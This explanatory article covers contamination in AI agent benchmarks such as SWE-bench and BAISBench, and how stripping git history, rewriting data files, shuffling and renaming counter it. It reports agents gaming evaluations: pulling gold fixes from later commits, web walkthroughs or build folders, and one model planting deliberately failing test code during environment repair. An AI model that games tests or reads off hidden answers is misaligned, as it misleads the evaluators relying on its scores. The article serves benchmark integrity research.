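# Removing metadata, shuffling and renaming in AI agent benchmarks: what these steps prevent and what they cannot

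## How an agent can reach the right answer without doing the task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by running code or calling other tools. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with stored answers. Most of the tasks come from public material such as open-source code, published datasets and historical records. Companies train language models on much of the same material, so a model's training data may already include a task and even its solution.

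Benchmark designers often alter the material before the agent sees it. They remove metadata such as version history, reorder rows or functions, and rename genes, companies or variables. They hope this will stop the agent from recognizing where the material came from without changing the task. How well this works depends on how the agent would otherwise have got the answer.

### A coding task and a data task

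SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, is the usual benchmark for coding agents. Each task starts with an issue, a bug report or request filed on the code-hosting site GitHub that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent gets the issue's text and the repository (the project's folder of code) as it stood before the fix. A scaffold, the software around the model, gives it tools and runs its steps. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a simple scaffold in which the model has a command line and a file editor, takes one action, reads the output and takes the next.

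When the agent stops, the evaluators run tests it has never seen. Some fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that the fix broke nothing else. The agent must pass all of them, as OpenAI (2026) explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The tests come from the pull request, the code change in which a human developer fixed the bug, and the developer's fix serves as the reference solution, or gold patch. In one task from Django, a Python web framework, the login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The agent has to find that function and stop the query in that case.

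*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) works through a data task from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions about published studies of gene activity in individual cells. The question is which of four genes marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The agent gets the study's data file. It should calculate how much more active each gene is in endothelial cells than in all the other cells, then pick the gene with the largest difference, which is PECAM1.

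A test artefact is anything the agent receives to work on, whether a repository, data file or task description. The answer key is what the evaluators score a run against, such as PECAM1 for the tendon question or the hidden tests for the Django bug. A match with the key does not show how the agent reached its answer. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data file and ran the question again. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, noted that the gene was missing but still received full marks for answering PECAM1 as "the only option left".

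### Three other places to find an answer

That answer came from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Training contamination means that the training data contains test material or its answers. Memorisation means that the weights store specific content that the model can reproduce or use.

A no-data baseline, in which the agent gets the question but not the files, is a simple way to test how much it can answer from its weights alone. On 18 BAISBench questions, Zhang and Li found that Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports a similar test in which GPT-5 answered 53.37% of BAISBench questions correctly with no data. The models and the selection of questions differ, so the two figures don't show a trend. Some of the correct answers reflect general knowledge of biology rather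 than memorisation of the test. PECAM1, for example, is a textbook marker that a biologist could name without opening the file. Either way, an agent can answer most of the questions correctly without doing the data analysis that the benchmark is meant to measure.

An agent can also find the answer during the test, either in the files of the test environment or on the web. This is leakage at run time. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own evaluations for it in late 2025. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, agents had found a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file. A repository's version history can also contain the later fix, and agents with internet access have looked up published walkthroughs. CAISI stresses that this leakage is separate from training contamination, because it can spoil a task newer than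 the model.

Evaluators can delete files that contain the answer and cut the network connection. Epoch AI does both for SWE-bench Verified, where its agents work offline on a repository without any history after the issue. These steps don't remove answers the model learned in training, which are stored in its weights. Evaluators rename and shuffle to try to keep the model from using those answers, by changing what it reads.

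### From cue to use

Memorised content can raise a score only if four things happen. The model must encounter a recognition cue, which is a feature of the artefact that points to a known source. It must then recognise the source, recall something about it, and use what it recalled in its answer.

OpenAI published a case that shows all four. In another Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and in its written reasoning it identified the code as a development version of Django 4.1 (cue and recognition), recalled a parameter `edit_only` "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and inferred that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI had judged 31 of the tasks GPT-5.2 solved to be almost impossible.

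A model may recognize Django but remember nothing about this bug. It may also remember the bug and gain nothing, if the issue already contains everything the tests require. Tests that require more are common, though. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, audited the SWE-Milestone benchmark and found that 25 of its 98 graded milestones had a test that depends on a name or path that the description omits and the agent cannot infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts without one. An agent that remembers the original project's names has an advantage on these tests, although Ding also found that removing them left the ranking of agents largely unchanged.

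If the designer replaces the word Django, the version number and the function names, the model has less to recognise, but these changes do not remove what it has memorised.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives some idea of how much this could matter. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the source text up to that fact and had it continue the text or answer a question at that point. To check whether it could recall the fact outside that context, they asked about it in different wordings and from both directions. (A model may know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked who played their first gig there.) GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet the strongest models failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without reasoning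 first.

Recall therefore depends heavily on how closely the prompt resembles the text the model learned from, so altering the prompt can reduce it. But letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, and an agent reasons at every step, possibly for dozens of steps. These were encyclopaedia facts rather than code patches, so the percentages will not carry over, but reasoning probably helps agents recall patches too.

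### The evidence from SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaner version of SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 were included. Scores on the benchmark became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them and urged other developers to do the same.

Faulty tests make contamination worse. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found material problems in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. A model that remembers the name from training can pass a test that is almost impossible for other models.

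To look for contamination directly, OpenAI set one model to interrogate others. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw task details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and it could change its prompts and even write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn a judge model labelled how much new task-specific information had come out, and how severe the contamination looked. For the strong cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published:

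- GPT-5.2 got the identifier of the login task and a fragment of its description. It produced the line `if username is None or password is None`, which is the condition in the gold patch. The fragment mentions only the username.
- Claude Opus 4.5 got an identifier and a short description of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the method, and quoted both the comment and the four lines of code that the developers had removed.
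- Gemini 3 Flash got nothing but an identifier. It returned the substance of the bug report and the corrected pattern for valid usernames, with the right line numbers.

The line numbers and the quoted comment are hard to explain as good guesses. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.2 example as the exact gold patch, which slightly overstates the match. The model put its new condition above the code that looks for the username under other keywords, whereas the real patch puts it below. The model evidently memorized the wording of the fix but not its position, and the recalled version would reject some legitimate logins if used unchanged.

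Questioning a model this way proves that the content is in its weights and that a determined questioner can extract it. It does not show what share of the 500 tasks is affected, and OpenAI published no count. It also does not show whether an agent would recall the content in an ordinary run, where nobody is pressing it to do so.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure what models recall about SWE-bench Verified tasks by revealing each issue gradually. Human experts split each issue into units of meaning and ordered them from broad to specific. A model first saw only the task's identifier and a few of these units, with no access to the repository, the gold patch or the tests. After every round, the experts compared the model's output with the hidden reference and looked for details not yet in the prompt. They then either revealed more units or stopped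 and pressed the model for concrete details. They sorted the results into four grades: no valid recall, recall of the affected files or symbols, recall of the repair's logic, and recall of the patch or tests themselves.

For every model evaluated, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of leakage. In more than 18%, which would be over 90 tasks, the leakage reached the patch or test grade.

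The 18% deserves more weight than the 65%. An experienced programmer can often guess from an issue which file is at fault, and so can a model that has never seen the project. According to the summary of Liang's *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models named the right file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. The gap is a sign of memory, but the 53% gives a rough idea of how often models can guess the path without it. Running the same staged experiment on issues newer than the models would have shown how much of the 65% also came from guessing, but Chen and colleagues describe no such run.

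*SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer benchmark that also uses real merged code changes, provides some evidence against wholesale copying. Agents' successful patches differed too much from the gold patches for verbatim copying to explain the successes. This is weaker evidence against recall in a case like `edit_only`, where one remembered word decides the result and the rest of the patch can be original.

### Why designers keep the old tasks

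Some people instead write new tasks that no model has seen, but this is expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, note that the 448 expert-written questions of GPQA, a science test, cost more than $120,000, and that the organisers of another test, HLE, set aside $500,000 for questions. Agent tasks need more than a question and an answer. For Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for real repositories. Each needed a sealed reference solution, with a median of 471 changed lines, and its own grader, which had to give that solution full marks and the untouched repository zero. Pigott keeps 76 of the 100 private because publishing them would restart the contamination.

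New tasks also cover less ground. Chen and colleagues criticize benchmarks that collect only recent issues for being small and missing many of the unusual bugs that large, mature projects accumulate over the years. The problem is even harder to solve for data tasks, because a new question about tendon cells needs a new tendon study, and nobody can create new historical events for tasks that use historical records.

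Researchers can also compare a model's scores on older and newer tasks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 17.27% of 110 issues that were newer than the model. The gap may arise partly because the model could not recall answers to the newer issues and partly because those issues were harder, and the two scores alone cannot separate these effects. An altered version of an old task keeps the same bug and tests, so researchers can compare the two versions directly.

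Switching to another existing benchmark has not solved the problem for long either. In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its interrogator had found less contamination and no complete gold patch. By July OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) had estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, and the company had withdrawn its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 included a footnote about evidence of memorisation on those tasks.

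Alteration takes comparatively little work, but its record outside agent benchmarks is poor. Sun and colleagues deliberately trained ten models on the questions of five question-answering benchmarks, then tried 20 ways of altering those questions, including paraphrase, translation and reordering the answer options. None of the 20 resisted contamination significantly better than leaving the questions unchanged across all five benchmarks. Alteration may work better for agent benchmarks, because a repository offers far more to alter than an exam question does.

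## Removing metadata from files and repositories

Metadata is information about a file or repository, such as who made it, when, under what name, and how it has changed since. Some metadata contains the answer to a task, such as the later fix in a repository's history or a table of finished results stored in a data file. Other metadata, such as an author's name, a date, a file name or an accession number (a dataset's catalogue number in a public archive), only identifies the source. An agent can't learn from it which gene marks endothelial cells, but may recognize which study it is looking at.

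Once an answer is removed from the files, no agent can find it there, and a script can check that it is gone. Removing an author's name still leaves many other cues from which a model might recognize the material, and no script can confirm that those cues are too weak for it to do so.

### How a repository contains its own fix

Most of these projects track their versions with a program called Git. Git saves each change as a commit, with its author, date and a message, in a hidden folder named `.git`. Every commit has a hash, a long identifier that Git computes from the commit's content. Branches and tags are names that point to particular commits, and HEAD marks the commit whose files are in the working folder.

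To set up a task, a designer copies the repository and moves HEAD back to the commit before the fix. This changes the files in the working folder, but the later commits stay in `.git`. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes containers (packaged test environments) used to train coding agents, where the main branch was typically thousands of commits ahead of HEAD. An agent can find the fix with a single command that lists all commits, even with the network off.

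CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for this kind of leakage at run time, in which the agent uses information that the designers did not intend it to have and that nobody would have in the situation the test imitates. For example, a developer fixing a bug can't read commits that haven't been written yet. In CAISI's logs for 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Opus 4 searched the commit history for a string of numbers and found a later commit that changed the tests for the bug it was fixing. No model opened the actual fix by searching the history. OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks by downloading a newer version of the library and reading the repaired code. CAISI concluded in late 2025 that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks.

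Retrieving existing solutions has since become more common among agents. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, had a model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Jain's 2026 post on the audit, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that the agent took the fix from the repository's history in 9% of runs and found it on the web in another 57%. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* reports that, on a benchmark the company Superconductor built from its own code, agents retrieved the solution in 49 of 339 runs and reused it directly in 32 of those.

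An agent can find the original fix in a repository's history without doing anything that looks like cheating. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one run on bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages, with the full history deliberately left in place. The bug description suggested that an old problem had come back. To see how the developers had originally fixed it, the agent searched the log for the issue number and opened the commit. A careful developer would also check the log for a returning bug, so an instruction not to cheat might not have stopped the agent.

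### SWE-bench Pro with and without the later commits

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, measured how much the later commits are worth. They ran each model five times on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, first in the containers as released and then in sanitised ones. The sanitised containers had the same files and the same history up to the starting commit, but nothing after it. The agents had no internet access in either case. These are the percentages of tasks solved for some of the models:

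| Model | Original containers | Sanitised containers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75 | 43.39 | −14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45 | 50.58 | −6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67 | 50.01 | −3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90 | 56.58 | −3.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57 | 57.45 | −1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58 | 53.70 | −0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00 | 54.50 | +0.50 |

The margin of error on each score is about 1.6 points, so the last three changes could be due to chance. The first four are too large to be explained that way, and they change the ranking. Opus 4.6 ranked third of the 13 models outside the Qwen family in the original containers and eighth in the sanitised ones.

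Gupta and colleagues put the inflation at up to 6.9% in the summary of their paper, but that figure leaves out the largest case. Qwen3-Coder Next, with its ordinary prompt, fell about twice as much, from 57.75% to 43.39%, when the benchmark was sanitised. Gupta and colleagues list the 57.75% as exceeding the 44.3% published by the model's developers. The sanitised score suggests that the extra 13 points came from the history and not from a better scaffold.

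In 5.33% of tasks, GPT-5.4 displayed the exact commit of the fix and then solved the task. Opus 4.6 did so in 4.67% and GPT-5.3 Codex in none. These figures are a lower bound on exposure, because an agent can also read the same change by comparing branches or by opening a later commit that repeats it. But GPT-5.4 lost only 3.32 points, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

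A model that gains nothing from leaked commits under one prompt may gain a lot under another. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to consult the history before editing any file, its score in the original containers rose from 51.40% to 66.81%, compared with 49.68% in the sanitised ones.

Jain reran SWE-bench Pro for Cursor with the repository history removed and network access restricted. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%, but Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Gupta and colleagues, however, found that Opus 4.6 lost almost seven points when only the history was removed. Differences in scaffolds and prompts may explain the disagreement. Jain notes that models tried to find the fix more often when prompted to keep working without stopping. A correction measured with one scaffold therefore can't simply be subtracted from scores obtained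 with another.

A partial clean-up may leave the leak in place. SWE-bench Multilingual extends SWE-bench to other programming languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the code for building the Multilingual containers removed later commits only from Python repositories. For other languages, it deleted the link to the online copy but left the local history intact, so agents could search it for the pull request number given in the task description. After a proper clean-up, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks, and Opus 4.7 dropped by 8 points. Copies downloaded before a clean-up can also keep the leak. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since stripped later history from their containers, but Cursor had downloaded its copies before then.

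### What has to go

For a repository, the list is longer than the later commits themselves:

- Branches and tags that point to commits after the starting point.
- Reflogs, in which Git records where each branch pointed earlier. They can still lead to a commit after its branch is gone.
- Remotes, the saved addresses of other copies, from which an agent with network access can download the later commits again.
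- Unreachable objects, which are commits that no name points to any more. Git will still display them to anyone who has the hash.
- Build products, caches and installed copies of the project. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes one agent that copied the missing code from a build folder and another that recovered it from a parallel source directory and then repaired the import errors.
- Version stamps, such as package metadata that names a release from after the fix.
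- File timestamps. *RepoClean* (2026) sets them all to a standard value. Its tasks ask agents to delete obsolete code that the designers have put back, and a recent timestamp could point to the files they touched.
- Links in the task description. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) strips any that lead back to the issue's own web page, where the agent could find the fix.

The tools that come with the operating system can also reveal that a bug has been fixed. One task in Cursor's audit used an old bug in jq, a program for processing data, but the container had a newer version of jq installed. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed version, failed, inferred that somebody had already fixed it, and then searched for the fix.

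The order of the steps matters because Git only discards commits that nothing points to. *Arctic-SWE* deletes every branch and tag, then the remotes, and only then runs Git's garbage collection, which erases unreachable objects. Grading still works because the gold patch comes from the dataset's records. *Code Isn't Memory* adds a check after the clean-up and does not start the run if any later commit remains. This check stopped 12 runs.

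*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) has the most thorough procedure. Its benchmark consists of 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects, and the agent builds each request on top of its own earlier work. The benchmark needs this procedure because the history in the source containers included the solutions to all the later requests.

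A procedure called sealing replaces the old `.git` folder with a new one that contains only the history up to the starting commit, with a single branch and no tags, reflogs or hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically). It doesn't just prune the old folder, because unreachable objects can survive garbage collection. Sealing also resets the installed package metadata to the version at the starting point, then deletes build products, caches, stray copies of the later code and any login credentials. It keeps the files that the original tests need, and the grader has a protected list of them.

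Four checks follow the sealing. First, a script confirms in a fresh container that HEAD is the starting commit, that Git finds no unreachable objects, that the files match the original byte for byte, and that Python loads the project from the test folder rather than another copy. AI agents then work through a checklist of things a script can miss, such as whether the temporary folder is empty and whether the container's size is plausible. Next, the developers' own patches must pass the hidden tests after each of the 20 requests, which shows that sealing has not broken the task. Finally, when the grader scores a run, it rebuilds the history and looks for commits that should not be there.

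Preparing the environment can also introduce new leaks. Cuadron and Gupta let GPT-5.6 repair environments that failed their checks. When they audited the results, they found names of hidden tests stored in the containers and, in some cases, code that deliberately made tests fail so the task would look valid. They discarded 32 environments.

### Deleting the whole history

A simpler method is to delete `.git` and start a new repository with one commit. *RepoClean* and Jain both do this, and Jain restores the original history when scoring so that the tests run as usual. *VulnBump* (2026) gets a similar result by copying only the starting commit. It also blocks GitHub and several mirror sites, except for two repositories whose setup has to download files from GitHub.

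Reducing the repository to a single commit leaves no branches or reflogs to overlook, but the agent loses the earlier commits as well as the later ones. Developers use old commits to find out when a bug appeared and why somebody wrote a line the way they did. Some software also needs the history to run normally. *PROBE* (2026) warns that programs which compute their version number from Git fall back to a default value when the history is missing.

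Rajendhran keeps the earlier commits for this reason, and all 339 agents in that audit used Git in some way. But an earlier commit can also contain the answer. If a bug has returned after an earlier repair, the old repair may show how to fix it again. *Code Isn't Memory* found five runs in which the agent had opened an old commit that changed the same file as the fix. Removing such commits would change the task, so the only option was to detect those runs and exclude them.

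None of these studies measured how much the older history helps by itself. Gupta and colleagues kept it in both conditions. Jain removed it along with the later commits and most network access, so Cursor's large drops could partly reflect the loss of legitimate help. The result for Opus 4.6 suggests that this part is small, since its score barely changed when it lost all three. But these tasks were ordinary bug fixes, and losing the history would hurt much more on tasks that require explaining why a piece of code exists. Jain accepts that some evaluations should keep history and web access because they measure how well agents use them.

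For bug-fixing benchmarks, the best default is probably to keep the earlier history in a rebuilt `.git` folder, as Cuadron and Gupta do, and to check the logs for runs that found the answer in an old commit. If nobody will read the logs, it is safer to reduce the history to a single commit.

### One writer for every data file

Data files can contain earlier results even though they have no commit history. The files in BAISBench use h5ad, a common format for single-cell data. Besides the main table of gene activity in each cell, an h5ad file can store the raw counts, further copies of the table, labels for the cells, and the output of analyses run before the file was published.

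This caused a problem for Zhang and Li, who edited such files to test whether an agent's answer would change with the data. In one version of the tendon file, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 became the correct marker. The stored summaries still contained the original evidence, so an agent that read them instead of the main table could have answered PECAM1 without relying on memory.

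The second problem, which was harder to foresee, came from gzip headers. Gzip is a common compression format that can store a file's original name and modification time in a header at the start of the compressed file. During development, one agent read a name in such a header and inferred that Zhang and Li had swapped something.

A single routine, called a canonical writer, now processes every file. It drops statistics for each gene, gene weights from earlier analyses, and other saved results. It keeps the main table, the raw counts, the additional copies, the cell labels and the embeddings, which are coordinates that place similar cells close together. Any edit to a gene goes into the main table and all its copies. For compressed tables, the writer creates a new header with the file's own name and a timestamp of zero.

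The task determines what to keep. An agent can't compare endothelial cells with other cells unless the file has labels for the endothelial ones. Embeddings also come from the original data, so they retain traces of it after an edit, but they describe cells and do not list values for individual genes. The gene weights were presumably removed because they do list such values.

The unedited original also goes through the writer. Otherwise it would keep its stored results while the edited versions lost theirs, and a difference in the agent's answers could come from that instead of the edit. Zhang and Li recommend the practice for all benchmarks based on data files. It removes results that a real analyst would probably look at first, but this is a small loss for a benchmark meant to measure analysis, because an agent that reads the answer from a stored table has not done the analysis.

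### Metadata that only identifies the source

Neither sealing nor the canonical writer hides the material's source. Cuadron and Gupta reset the version stamp to the starting version, which is still a real version of a real project. Zhang and Li give the agent files with the benchmark's original names.

Yu, You and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLinker*, tested what happens when identifying details go too, although in a prediction task and not with agents. They collected models and datasets from the sharing platform Hugging Face and asked which models had a reported result on which datasets. Each item had a short text description, which they masked at four levels:

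- L0 removes the scores.
- L1 also masks the names of datasets.
- L2 also masks the type of task.
- L3 also masks names that identify the item itself, and phrases that sound like a leaderboard.

Language models that worked from the text got worse between L1 and L3. Their average precision, which is high when real pairs rank above false ones, fell from 0.820 to 0.738, and the correlation between their yes-or-no predictions and the truth fell from 0.615 to 0.419. Graph neural networks, which also learn from known links between models and datasets, hardly changed. One network's average precision went from 0.283 at L0 to 0.300 at L3, and another's went from 0.149 to 0.146.

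Yu and colleagues take the decline as confirmation that the descriptions can contain shortcuts. That is plausible for the names and leaderboard phrases, but the type of task is ordinary evidence. If a description says that a model translates text, it is reasonable to predict that somebody has tested it on a translation dataset. Masking the task type removes this evidence along with any shortcut, and the published figures for the language models don't separate the two effects. The graph models' results stayed stable without the masked details, so their scores can't have depended much on recognising a name.

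An agent is more like the language models in this respect, because it mostly works from text. Designers who remove names and descriptions should therefore expect even an agent that has memorised nothing to score somewhat lower.

Removing metadata does not remove what a model has memorised. This matters for Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark because only one of its 4,404 distinct requests is newer than the earliest training cutoff they compared, and some of the models could continue pieces of the developers' patches almost word for word. The code also identifies the project. A Django repository with no history, authors, dates or version number still has `django` in import statements throughout its files, and its functions still have the names that appeared in the model's training data.

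## Shuffling rows, fields and code definitions

A data file or repository stripped of its metadata still has its contents in their published order, which a model may recognise just as it recognises a name. Designers can shuffle the rows of a table, its fields (the columns), the options of a multiple-choice question, or the functions in a source file without changing the contents.

### What order can reveal

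Well-known tables usually circulate as CSV files, and tutorials often print the first few rows. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the opening rows of a file and asked for the next ones. Both models could recite them for all six tables that were freely available online before 2021, but for none of the five that were newer or harder to get. For two of the six, Adult (census records) and Housing, there was no sign that the models had memorised rows from the middle of the file. Shuffling the rows of such a table breaks up the one passage that the model can recite.

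The position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question can raise a score without any memory of the question. In *ToolGate* (2026), a procedure for building science questions that require tools, the model that wrote the questions put the correct answer at C in 43.9% of them. GPT-5.4 chose C in 66% of its attempts, so it was right 86.0% of the time when the answer was C and 29.4% otherwise. Shuffling the options brought its accuracy to between 28% and 33% for every position. Even after shuffling, the correct answer was one of the two middle values in 80% of the questions, so an agent that always guessed one of those two would be right 40% of the time.

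Some researchers shuffle answer options to look for contamination, because a model that has memorised "the answer is B" should do worse when the correct answer moves to another letter. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini lost 27 to 45 points on medical questions when the options were shuffled. But such a drop doesn't prove memorisation. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) shuffled lists of 20 options, and Qwen3-8B changed 17.8% of its answers. It still changed 15.3% when the plausible options kept their places and letters and only the options it had practically ruled out moved, which a memorised letter can't explain. The effect also varies a lot between tests. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), shuffling the options changed scores on video benchmarks by at most 1.3 points.

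### Which shuffles are valid

A shuffle is valid if the correct answer does not depend on the order. Shuffling the rows of a patient file does not change the patients' average age, but it makes "Which patient enrolled first?" unanswerable if the file has no enrolment dates. Answer options can also depend on their order. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of Portuguese law, had 18 questions with options such as "All of the above" or "Both options a) and b) are possible". It kept the original order if an option mentioned another by letter. If the last option was "all" or "none of the above", it shuffled only the options before it.

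Shuffling a table must keep each row intact. A column's count, mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation don't depend on the order of its values, but the correlation between two columns depends on which values share a row. For example, the rows (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) give a correlation of 1 in any order. If a script shuffles only the second column and produces (1, 4), (2, 2) and (3, 6), both means stay the same but the correlation falls to 0.5.

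Benchmark designers can also shuffle columns, as long as each column keeps its heading. Shuffling rows invalidates anything that depends on neighbouring rows, such as a running total or the change since the previous row.

Any information left in a dataset for the agent to analyse can also help it recognise the dataset. A table of 150 flowers with four measurements each, in three groups of 50, is recognisable as the Iris dataset in any order. Bordt and colleagues showed that a single row can be enough. They took a random row, removed one highly distinctive value, such as a name or a measurement with many decimal places, and asked the model to supply it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do this for Titanic, Diabetes and Wine. Nobody can work out a passenger's name from the fare, so the models must have memorised it. The test doesn't depend on the order of the rows.

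*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti et al., 2025) turned this into a multiple-choice test. A model either picks the real row from five candidates or fills in missing values from five sets of options. Models beat random guessing on four of eight public datasets. This is weaker evidence of memory, because common sense helps. For example, someone listed as a husband in census data is probably a man. On Titanic, part of the advantage remained even when Silvestri and colleagues drew each column's values independently, which destroys the real rows. But accuracy dropped substantially when they replaced the column names and categories with codes, so the models also relied on familiar labels, which a shuffle leaves in place.

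*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) withheld every row of one class and then asked for their labels. Conventional methods score zero because they never see the missing label. A language model recovered the labels almost perfectly for Iris and a breast cancer dataset. It may have remembered only the dataset's classes, not its individual rows, but even that required recognising the dataset.

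### Reordering the definitions in a source file

Code is harder to shuffle than a table because some parts must come before others. The framework of Chen and colleagues, SchrodingerRepo, reorders Python files in four steps:

1. It finds the definitions that can move. These are neighbouring functions and classes in a file, and neighbouring methods in a class. Other statements stay where they are, and definitions can't move past them.
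2. It builds a graph of dependencies. If Python needs one definition in order to read another, the graph has an arrow between them. This happens when a class extends another class, for example, or when a function's default value uses an earlier name. A call inside a function's body doesn't count, because Python looks up that name only when the function runs.
3. It draws a random order that respects all the arrows. If only one order is possible, the original stays.
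4. It runs the project's tests. Tests that passed before must still pass, and the tests for the bug must still fail. Otherwise the reordering has broken the code or accidentally fixed the bug.

Suppose a file contains four functions, `retry`, `load`, `clean` and `plot`. If none depends on another, they can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If `load` has the decorator `@retry`, Python calls `retry` as soon as it defines `load`, so `retry` must come before `load`. This is true of half of the orders, which leaves 12. If a fixed statement also separates `retry` and `load` from `clean` and `plot`, only two orders remain. A file with many such constraints will look much the same after reordering.

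Chen and colleagues reordered only the files that the gold patch changes, because processing whole repositories would have cost too much. Designers who copy this shortcut should include the reordered files in the starting commit. Otherwise Git will list them as modified, revealing to the agent which files need the fix.

These are the results on SWE-bench Verified when reordering was the only alteration, averaged over three random versions of each task:

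| Model | Solved, original order (%) | Solved, reordered (%) | Change (points) | Change in number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 43.0 | −1.6 | +6.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 43.4 | −3.4 | +17.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 72.0 | −0.8 | +2.9% |

Only the drop for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant. Renaming alone lowered the same models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Reordering probably matters less because agents find much of their code by searching for names, which works wherever a function is in the file.

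Even the 3.4 points may not all come from lost memory. Programmers tend to put related functions next to each other, so a reordered file could be harder to follow for an agent that has never seen the project. Testing reordering alone on issues newer than the model would help separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues tested newer issues only with all their alterations combined.

### Shuffled cells and genes

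A null edit is a change that leaves the correct answer and the evidence for it intact. Zhang and Li made one for each of their 18 BAISBench questions. They shuffled the order of the main table's rows (cells) and columns (genes), and renamed the donors and the barcodes, the codes that identify individual cells. Then they recalculated the statistic that decides each question, such as the difference in PECAM1 activity between endothelial and other cells, and confirmed that it still supported the same answer.

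The Claude agents gave the same answer before and after the edit in 98% of cases. Two runs on unchanged data agreed equally often, so the edit caused no measurable disruption.

The result does not rule out that the agents remembered the answers. An agent that always answered PECAM1 without opening the file would also agree with itself every time. These agents could answer most of the questions without any data, and the edit did not change the gene names or the questions, so the agents could still answer from memory.

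The agreement is weaker evidence that the edit was harmless than it seems, because an agent that can answer from memory may give the same answer even after an edit that ruins the data. The recalculated statistic is better proof that the data still contain the evidence.

Zhang and Li also shuffled the lines of the files for four synthetic problems from GeneBench-Pro, a genetics benchmark where memory offers little help. Claude Opus 5.5's answers agreed in all pairs of runs on unchanged data, but in only 58% of pairs after the shuffle. The drop could partly be chance, since there were only four problems with three runs of each. It could also mean that the agent relied on line order. One of the problems follows genetic variants over time, and an agent that assumed the lines were in chronological order would get it wrong after a shuffle.

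### When the order is the evidence

Order is part of the data in time series, event logs, DNA sequences and the chains of coding requests in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark. For example, nobody can forecast tomorrow's share price from last month's prices in random order.

If every row has a date, shuffling the rows is valid but achieves little, because the agent can sort them again. Designers can still shuffle larger units, such as the patients in a medical file or the companies in a market dataset, while keeping each patient's visits or each company's prices in sequence. For market data, they can also replace calendar dates with relative ones.

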